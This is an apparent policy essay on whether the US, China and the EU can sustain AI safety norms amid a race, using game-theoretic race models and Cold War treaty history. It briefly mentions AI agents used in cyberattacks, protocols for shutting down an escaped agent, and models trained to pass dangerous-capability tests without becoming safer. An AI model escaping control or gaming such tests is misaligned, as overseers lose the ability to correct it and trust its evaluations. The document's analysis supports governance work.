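Restraint is harder to observe than an arms build-up. A company can keep a dangerous model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its owner ran a safety test, and better verification methods are still in development. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor the promise to keep humans in military decisions.

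AI is unusual because of the fear that a small lead could be decisive. If AI systems took over much of AI research, the country with the best ones might stay ahead permanently. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a standoff in which rival countries respond by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which could slow development without a treaty. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects, and a mistake could start a war. Nobody knows whether a small lead would be decisive, but governments may act as if it would.

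### Relative gains

In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed the realist worry about a rival's larger gains as U = V − k(W − V). U is the value a state places on cooperating, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose the US would gain 4 from a joint testing scheme and China would gain 6. If k is 0, the US values the scheme at 4 and joins. If k is 3, the value falls to 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, and the US refuses.

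A safety test can create such a gap even if it applies equally to every country. The leading country's models reach a dangerous level first, so they fail first. While the leader waits, its lead shrinks, and the country behind will face the same test only later.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains matter less when there are many states of similar size, because a state that refuses to deal with one rival falls behind the others that do. With only two countries at the frontier, this effect does little to reduce US and Chinese concerns about relative gains. The EU has few frontier developers and so less of a lead to lose, which makes it easier for Brussels to propose strict tests but also for Washington to suspect its motives.

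### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of these pressures. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

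Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Shared identity enters the model through e, because a team that gives weight to its rival's welfare has a low e. A selfish team might also have a low e if it expects the winner to share the benefits.

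Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. With enmity (e) at 1, the follower would prefer any chance of winning to letting the leader win. The leader can be sure of winning only by cutting its safety to 0.3, so that the follower would have to drop all precautions to overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With e at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower could overtake only by cutting its safety below 0.3, which would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower has no reason to try. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

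The table shows the average risk for two teams over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas. When μ is higher, capability counts for more, so a team gains less by cutting corners.

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
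| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Information about capabilities usually increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, even its own, has an even chance of winning and would risk spoiling a victory by cutting corners on safety. A team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to take that risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. As μ rises, their risk-taking matters less, because a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

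Adding teams generally increases the danger. With μ and e both at 1 and no information, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because extra teams then make a strong and careful winner more likely. Armstrong and his colleagues recommend merging projects and building trust. These recommendations could conflict for the three blocs, because if the EU and the US merged their efforts against China, there would be fewer teams but probably more enmity between them.

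The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single winner, a single prize, and teams that know exactly how much risk they run. It also holds enmity fixed. Constructivists would expect enmity to change during the race, since a team that sees its rival cut corners may come to dislike the rival more.

### Luck, trust and secrecy

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the state with the best score always wins. A lead only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and 73% if m is 10. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more care.

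In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, with m above about 6 in the plotted case. Below that, public knowledge reduces the danger more often than it increases it, because rivals may discover that their capabilities are far apart and compete less.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues give historical examples of information slowing a race and of information speeding one up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information would have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 intensified competition by showing Americans that they were close behind in space and could catch up. The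 researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it, but they suggest that publishing the results of AI safety tests could lead a rival either to slow down or to compete harder.

The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, but both American and Chinese AI systems could cause a disaster. When both sides' precautions matter, each side relies on the other's and takes fewer of its own. If neither side knows its own capability, enmity is at its highest, and both sides' precautions count equally, then each side chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless complete safety was already worth choosing.

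Enmity also affects whether a wide gap between rivals is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that research as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study with human participants, is consistent with this.

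In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and model their problem with two companies, though they think the model may also apply to the US and China. In the model, each company keeps going whatever the other does if the danger is small compared with the profits, but prefers to stop if the danger is large and the other stops too.

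In one version of the model, each company suspects that the other might never stop, and the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust they almost certainly stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

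### An illustration with numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows how goodwill, patience and secrecy interact. Two powers each choose either to race or to show restraint, which means testing models and holding back any that fail. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets T and the other gets 0.

Let T be 5. A selfish power facing a restrained rival will race, because 5 is more than 3. Now suppose that it counts each point its rival gets as worth w points of its own. Restraint is then worth 3 + 3w, while racing is still worth 5 because the rival gets nothing. In general, restraint is the best answer to restraint if

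w ≥ (T − 3) / 3

The more a lone racer can win, the more the two powers must care about each other. The w they need is 1/3 if T is 4 and 2/3 if T is 5. A racer can also exploit this care. A power with a w of 2/3 would keep restraining itself even against a racer, because it would value the racer's 5 points at 3.3 and would get only 1.7 from racing back. Wendt thought that states needed to believe in each other's self-restraint for much the same reason.

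Selfish powers can still cooperate if they meet again. Suppose that w is 0 and each threatens to race for ever once the other has raced. Racing gains T − 3 now but costs 2 in every later round. If each power multiplies the value of the next round by δ, that of the round after by δ², and so on, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)

For T = 5 this is 1/2. If racing stays hidden for one further round, the racer collects 5 points twice before the other side responds, so δ² must be at least 1/2 and δ at least about 0.71. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same effect in a more realistic model, in which the longer a company can hide what it has built, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to keep both to a safe pace.

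Goodwill and patience can partly replace each other. The table shows the δ that restraint requires when T is 5. A negative w means a concern with relative gains, and a w of −0.2 corresponds to a k of 0.25 in Grieco's formula.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (w) | Racing seen at once | Racing hidden for one further round |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

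A w of 0.2 is far too small to prevent racing in a single round, but it helps over many rounds. With these numbers, exposing racing immediately helps more, lowering the required δ from 0.71 to 0.50. At a w of −1, when each side cares only about the gap between them, no δ below 1 is enough.

All of this assumes that there will be a next round. If one side could win for good by racing once, the threat of later punishment would not deter it, and both sides would hold back only if w were at least 2/3. A belief that AI offers a decisive lead therefore undermines the institutionalist case for cooperation, which relies on repeated dealings and reputation.

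### Chip controls

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Biden's last rule, in January 2025, also limited how much computing power most other countries could buy. Carvajal and Liu (2025) report in *Biden unveils last round of AI chip curbs aimed at China, Russia* that analysts thought the aim was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, then rescinded it on 16 November 2026.

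The rule that replaced it covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that would give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An American think tank estimates that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

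These controls have not broken any shared safety rule, because no such rule covers chips. The new November rule also did not stop the Shenzhen summit three days later. The controls do more damage to the prospects for shared identity, because they make it harder for Beijing to believe in American restraint. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials are being asked to work on comparing safety tests with the same department that is restricting their access to chips.

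An American official could reply that the controls give the US more time for safety research, since a country with a comfortable lead can test without falling behind. Stafford and his colleagues' result partly supports this, but only if enmity is low, and the controls probably increase enmity.

### Hacking and espionage

Some evidence supports Bessent's argument that the US should keep its lead because Chinese models are dangerous. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular got GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, to complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

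The evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Researchers at the American company Palo Alto Networks examined a Chinese hacker's server and found that he had used an AI agent powered by DeepSeek to choose and attack targets on its own. None of the agent's attacks succeeded, but he got into three systems by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026).

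A more serious case emerged in December 2026. American officials suspect hackers tied to China of using Artex, an AI-powered hacking tool, to breach networks at several US agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI (Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Beijing denies such accusations. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky had linked Artex to Chinese hackers.

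However, Chinese hackers can also use American models. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to attack about 30 organisations. An American lead in AI wouldn't prevent such attacks and could give the hackers a better tool.

Spying has done more direct damage to cooperation on safety. A hacking group aligned with China has tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. These specialists often join unofficial talks between the two countries, so the campaign gives them reason to distrust their Chinese contacts. The same article reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models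 on Claude's answers.

Hacking and spying weaken shared identity, because the victim learns each time that its rival isn't holding back. They also reduce openness. Anthropic says it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies have said that competition changed their rules. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague cited a global competition for AI leadership to explain the new policy, and said they thought democracies should lead. Two months later OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any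 adjustment and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Both changes weakened a rule. OpenAI's clause weakens its rule even if the company never uses it, because one developer can now cite another's lapse as an excuse. The company could fairly answer that if it held back alone, it would only lose customers to a less careful developer. Armstrong and his colleagues' model supports that answer for a single team, but if every team reasons this way, they all end up with less safety than any of them wanted.

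The EU also weakened a rule when it delayed its high-risk duties, though it changed only the timetable. The Commission presented the delay as a way to help European companies compete, but it was also practical because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. European leaders now talk about AI largely in terms of catching up. At a summit in Dublin, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU needed at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty", The Brussels Times reports. So far, competition has led the EU to ease its rules for hiring software more than its rules for frontier models.

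### Talk of a race

American leaders of both parties have described AI as a race with China. In January 2025 a Biden official defended the new chip rule by saying that "every minute counts". Trump's July 2025 policy plan was titled *Winning the Race*. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. A three-month safety test looks reckless to people who see AI this way.

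Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages secrecy and haste and makes it harder to negotiate. The race argument has since become a standard objection to restraint. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that when industry leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, opponents feared a voluntary slowdown would help China. Race language harms shared identity most, because it defines the other side as the one to beat. It may then weaken rules too, but it is hard to show that a particular rule failed because of a speech rather than the interests behind the speech.

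### What can rivals share safely?

Safety research can also make AI models more capable. The best-known case is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it helped turn chatbots into successful products. An American official might therefore worry that a joint safety project would mostly improve Chinese models.

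Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues ask in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) whether work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

A protocol for shutting down an escaped agent can be written without revealing how anyone trained the agent, and so can a common form for reporting incidents. Research on verification helps each side check on the other, and both need the method to be public before they will trust it.

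Tests for dangerous capabilities are riskier to share. Questions about making pathogens reveal which steps matter, and a developer who has them could train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. A rival could use detailed results to find a model's weaknesses. The US and China could still agree on how to run a test while each kept its own questions secret, but they would then need other evidence that the two sets were equally hard.

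Sharing safety research can change the AI race even when it looks harmless. If a new safety technique made powerful models cheaper to control, developers might use the savings to release them sooner. That would give the EU, the US and China a reason to agree on rules for release as well as on research.

### Is there really a race?

Critics of race language think it misdescribes the choice the US and China face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that this choice is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best policy whatever the other side does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) They argue that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and forget that racing prompts the rival to race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest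 could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

In the earlier illustration, suppose that winning alone is worth 5 but carries an even chance of a disaster worth 0. T is then 2.5, which is less than the 3 that mutual restraint brings. Even in a single round, a selfish power would match its rival's restraint. But it would still race if it expected its rival to, so it would need assurance about what the rival was doing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a disaster is, and experts differ widely on that.

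There is also some doubt about whether China is running the same race. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first. Beijing's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan set targets for how widely people and companies should use AI, not for how powerful it should become. Bessent has since remarked on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy legally. A government in a desperate race would presumably want every chip it could get, although Bessent thinks the Chinese are holding off to build up their own chip industry.

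These signs aren't conclusive, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have named AGI as their goal, and Beijing could change its plans if it came to believe that a lead was decisive. American officials can't safely assume it won't. But much of the pressure on American companies comes from other American companies. OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors doesn't mention China, and it would apply equally if the competitor were Anthropic or Google.

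## Have norms between rivals survived competition before?

Competition led Google and OpenAI to loosen their own promises, but some norms between far more hostile rivals have lasted for decades. Washington and Moscow kept to a treaty limiting missile defences for thirty years. They signed a ban on biological weapons the same spring, but the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. The two countries were equally hostile in both cases, so hostility can't explain why only one of the treaties held.

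### The missile-defence treaty of 1972

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the US and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites against nuclear missiles, a limit they later cut to one. Both would be safer if they stayed exposed to attack, because a side that could shoot down the other's missiles might think it could strike first and survive, and the other would build more missiles to get through.

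American scientists and strategists developed this argument around 1960. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treats them as an epistemic community whose ideas the US government adopted and the Soviet Union later shared. The argument reached Moscow partly through Pugwash, a series of private conferences for scientists from both sides. In early 1964 the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash meeting in India. Soviet participants did not accept the argument at first, and their American colleagues had to work hard to persuade them, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

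Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that such contacts changed Soviet policy. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, finds the case powerful and notes that the scientists' personal credibility won them a hearing. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) quotes a 1972 report from a Soviet archive in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. But he wrote the report to win continued government support for the group, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Adler lists other Soviet motives, including fear of America's technological lead and the hope of saving money.

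Interests explain the American side at least as well. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted defences at twelve sites because he expected American technology to outclass anything the Soviets could build. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, which covered two sites, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird then backed a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to roughly the level of defences Congress would fund in the US. He and his allies made sure the treaty allowed research and included a right to withdraw, so the US could build more defences later. Other American officials supported the same treaty because they thought missile defences would always be dangerous.

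The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty while they were still rivals. Less than three weeks earlier, President Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

Each side could check on the other by satellite, and the treaty forbade both to interfere with this monitoring or hide what they were doing, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Article XIII also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could raise ambiguous cases and volunteer information (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1979) examined Soviet compliance with the 1972 agreements, it questioned the current and former American commissioners in closed session, with intelligence officials beside them.

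This system faced a serious test in the 1980s, when the US found a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. American negotiators at the treaty's third review had orders to get the radar dismantled, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. President Reagan's officials also interpreted the treaty loosely to allow tests of new kinds of defence, but the technology wasn't ready.

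The US left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were unusually good. Its formal notice to Moscow in December 2001 described the relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. When the withdrawal took effect six months later, Bush (2002) said in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the two countries increasingly had common values. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but no threat, because Russian missiles could get through any defence. In *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, Boese (2002) reported little protest.

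The norm survived the Cold War, then lapsed when the two presidents spoke of each other as partners. By then the US worried more about missiles from smaller states, and its defensive technology had improved. Despite the friendlier relations, Washington gave Russia's objections little weight. Russia abandoned the START II arms treaty the day after the American withdrawal took effect, and in 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to the withdrawal.

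### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the US had nuclear weapons and saw little need for others. The US therefore gave up little by accepting the ban. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

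Unlike the ABM Treaty, the convention had no workable way to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile launchers, but a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and the convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded after the ban. It dated back to 1928, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The historian Milton Leitenberg told Congress that it came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). Some belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. In 1979 anthrax leaked from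 a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Nobody outside Russia knows for certain why Soviet leaders broke the ban on biological weapons. The 900-page standard history of the programme does not establish whom the weapons were meant for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. One theory blames American deception, because the US fed Moscow false information that could have suggested an American programme still existed. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this had no effect on the decision.

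President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992 and banned it by decree, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CISSM nevertheless says both he and Gorbachev failed to end it. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The US government still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

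Governments kept endorsing the ban on biological weapons even though not all of them obeyed it. Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims a right to the weapons. The US also kept to the ban after it began to suspect Soviet cheating. This is some evidence that the norm mattered, although American generals had little interest in the weapons anyway.

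Millionshchikov's report lists the ban on biological weapons as another Pugwash success, alongside the ABM Treaty. Even if the scientists helped persuade Moscow to sign both, that can't explain why it largely kept the ABM Treaty but broke the biological weapons ban. The difference in the chance of getting caught is a better explanation. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons ban, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspections.

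### The pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The United States drew this distinction, and China had not previously accepted it.

The pledge had more to do with pressure than with shared identity. The US had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. China also wanted the visit to go well. A norm cascade seemed to begin within months, as the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same rule and China made a similar promise to Britain.

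Chinese hacking did fall. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported on 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The monthly number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the embarrassment of public exposure. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the fall might reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

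The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but the following year they began a trade war. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was clearly violating the agreement, and in December the US charged two Chinese hackers with targeting companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusation. The pledge had given China reason to be more careful for perhaps two years. China gained little from it except avoiding sanctions, which became less valuable once there were tariffs and relations had already gone bad.

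### Warships and unanswered calls

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed one another so often that officers feared an accidental war. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed one day before the ABM Treaty, required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop aiming weapons at passing ships in mock attacks. It also required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review complaints.

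Both navies wanted the agreement because both could lose ships and men. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credits the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters and notes that the yearly meetings continued as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Naval officers ran the meetings with little publicity, so neither side gained much by making speeches. The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, though it did not prevent every clash. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

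The US and China have similar arrangements, but China has refused or cancelled military contacts during disputes. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, agreed to set up a defence telephone link in 2008, and adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014. China cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined and later said that the US had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two sides began to restore military contacts only after Xi met Biden in November 2023.

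China and the US disagree about what such channels are for. Chinese officials have long suspected that safer encounters would encourage the US to send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast. Refusing to talk is also one of the few ways China can show displeasure without using force or harming its own economy. The Soviet navy, by contrast, sailed close to American ships all over the world and needed the rules for its own operations.

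The new channel for AI incidents could have the same problem. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. If officials need political permission to answer the phone, they can't ensure that it does.

### The transatlantic test

If shared identity protects norms anywhere, it should protect them between the EU and the US, including the norm against threatening each other with force. NATO, founded in 1949, links most EU countries to the US through common defence plans, shared intelligence and thousands of officials who work together every week.

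Trump put pressure on all of this at once. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and that spring he announced steep tariffs on European goods. The EU suspended its planned retaliation and in July accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports to the US. The dispute over digital rules then led the US to ban Thierry Breton from entering the country.

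The most serious confrontation came in January 2026. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland, and Trump threatened eight countries, six of them EU members, with extra tariffs until Denmark agreed to sell the island. European leaders discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American exports. On 21 January Trump said he would not use force, and later that day he dropped the tariff threat after talking to NATO's secretary general.

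There was no fighting, so the norm held in the narrowest sense. But Deutsch's definition requires real assurance that the members will not fight, and Denmark had lost some of that assurance. In December 2025 its military intelligence service warned that the US no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. Public trust had also fallen. In a November 2025 poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, only 16% of EU respondents considered the US an ally, though many more called it a necessary partner.

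Cooperation between specialists held up better:

- In August 2025 agencies from the US, seven EU countries and five other countries jointly published a detailed warning about Chinese hackers and how to find them.
- In September 2025 an EU court upheld the agreement that lets companies send personal data to the US.
- NATO leaders reaffirmed their duty to defend one another at their summit in June 2025, after European members had promised to spend much more on defence.

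Common interests can explain all three, since Chinese hackers threaten both sides and European companies need American cloud services. Intelligence sharing is more revealing, because each side has to trust the other to handle the information well. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful and sometimes no longer shared information with the Americans, though they still described working relations as good.

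The pattern partly supports constructivists, because officials in these networks kept warning each other about dangers while their leaders quarrelled. The US and China have no comparable networks. But even in the closest of the three relationships, political leaders could damage the networks within a year. The American request to keep new AI models from Britain until the US had tested them shows the same weakness outside the EU.

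### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence alone can't explain this, because nuclear powers have often fought enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The US did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. Its leaders increasingly felt that using them would be wrong, or at least that others would condemn it.

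Tannenwald's best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from officials who disliked it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others, and complained in private that public opinion stood in the way. They would have had little to complain about if the norm had been mere talk. By 1991, according to Tannenwald, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons.

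The deterrence explanation is stronger than it first appears. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but they had Soviet and Chinese support, so a nuclear strike on either risked a wider war. Nuclear weapons were also poorly suited to jungle fighting, and a strike that failed to win the war would have made them less frightening. T. V. Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) takes a middle position, in which leaders hold back largely because they fear damaging their reputation and setting a dangerous precedent.

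Surveys suggest that ordinary Americans don't feel a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would save 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% approved, even when the strike would kill two million civilians. The respondents weren't responsible for the decision and had nobody to argue with them, so their answers are weak evidence of what a president would do. But the answers do show that public revulsion might not stop a president from ordering a strike.

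Russia's war in Ukraine is a more recent test of the nuclear taboo, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no ally bound to defend it with them. After Russian threats in 2022, Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use of nuclear weapons in the war, as we would expect of a third party that shared the norm. But the US also privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, so deterrence alone may have prevented their use. The taboo and deterrence have reinforced each other for so long that their effects are hard to separate. Neither explanation depends on shared identity, since the US and the Soviet Union refrained from using nuclear weapons against each other throughout the Cold War without seeing themselves as one group.

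### What the lasting norms had in common

The table rates each norm on four conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Norm | Mutual vulnerability | Visible compliance | Low cost | Routine contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on missile defence | High | High | At first | Yes | Lasted 30 years |
| Biological weapons ban | Medium | Low | For the US | Little | Secretly broken |
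| No commercial hacking | Uneven | Medium | Not for China | Some | About two years of restraint |
| Incidents at Sea | High | High | Yes | Every year | Outlived the Soviet Union |
| US–China defence line | High | High | Not politically | Often interrupted | Unanswered in 2023 |
| No force between the EU and US | Uneven | High | Yes | Constant | Held, with less trust |
| No use of nuclear weapons | High | Complete | Usually | Some | Unbroken since 1945 |

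The missile-defence and biological treaties are the most useful pair to compare because the same two rivals signed both in the same year. The clearest difference between them was how visible violations were. Visibility alone isn't enough to sustain a norm, though, since everyone could see that China had declined Austin's call and Beijing still found refusing worthwhile.

What a country gives up by keeping an agreement can also change. The US gave up little under the ABM Treaty while Congress refused to fund more defences and the technology was poor, but gave up much more once neither was true. Maurer concludes that agreements last longest when groups with different aims can all support them and when they can adapt to new circumstances. Routine contact helps partly because specialists who meet regularly can settle small disputes and update the rules before one side decides to leave.

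These seven norms are not a fair sample, since historians write more about famous treaties than about forgotten promises. Some of the conditions may also be results of a norm's success. For example, navies that trust an agreement will find it easier to keep meeting.

### Which of these does AI offer?

AI makes rivals vulnerable to each other, but less certainly than nuclear weapons did. In 1972 the American and Soviet leaders both knew that a nuclear war would destroy their countries. Today each government can still believe that having better AI would keep it safe. Evangelista stresses that American and Soviet restraint came at a time of rough nuclear parity, and asks whether China would accept limits without it. An agreement on AI would also require China to accept limits while it is behind the US.

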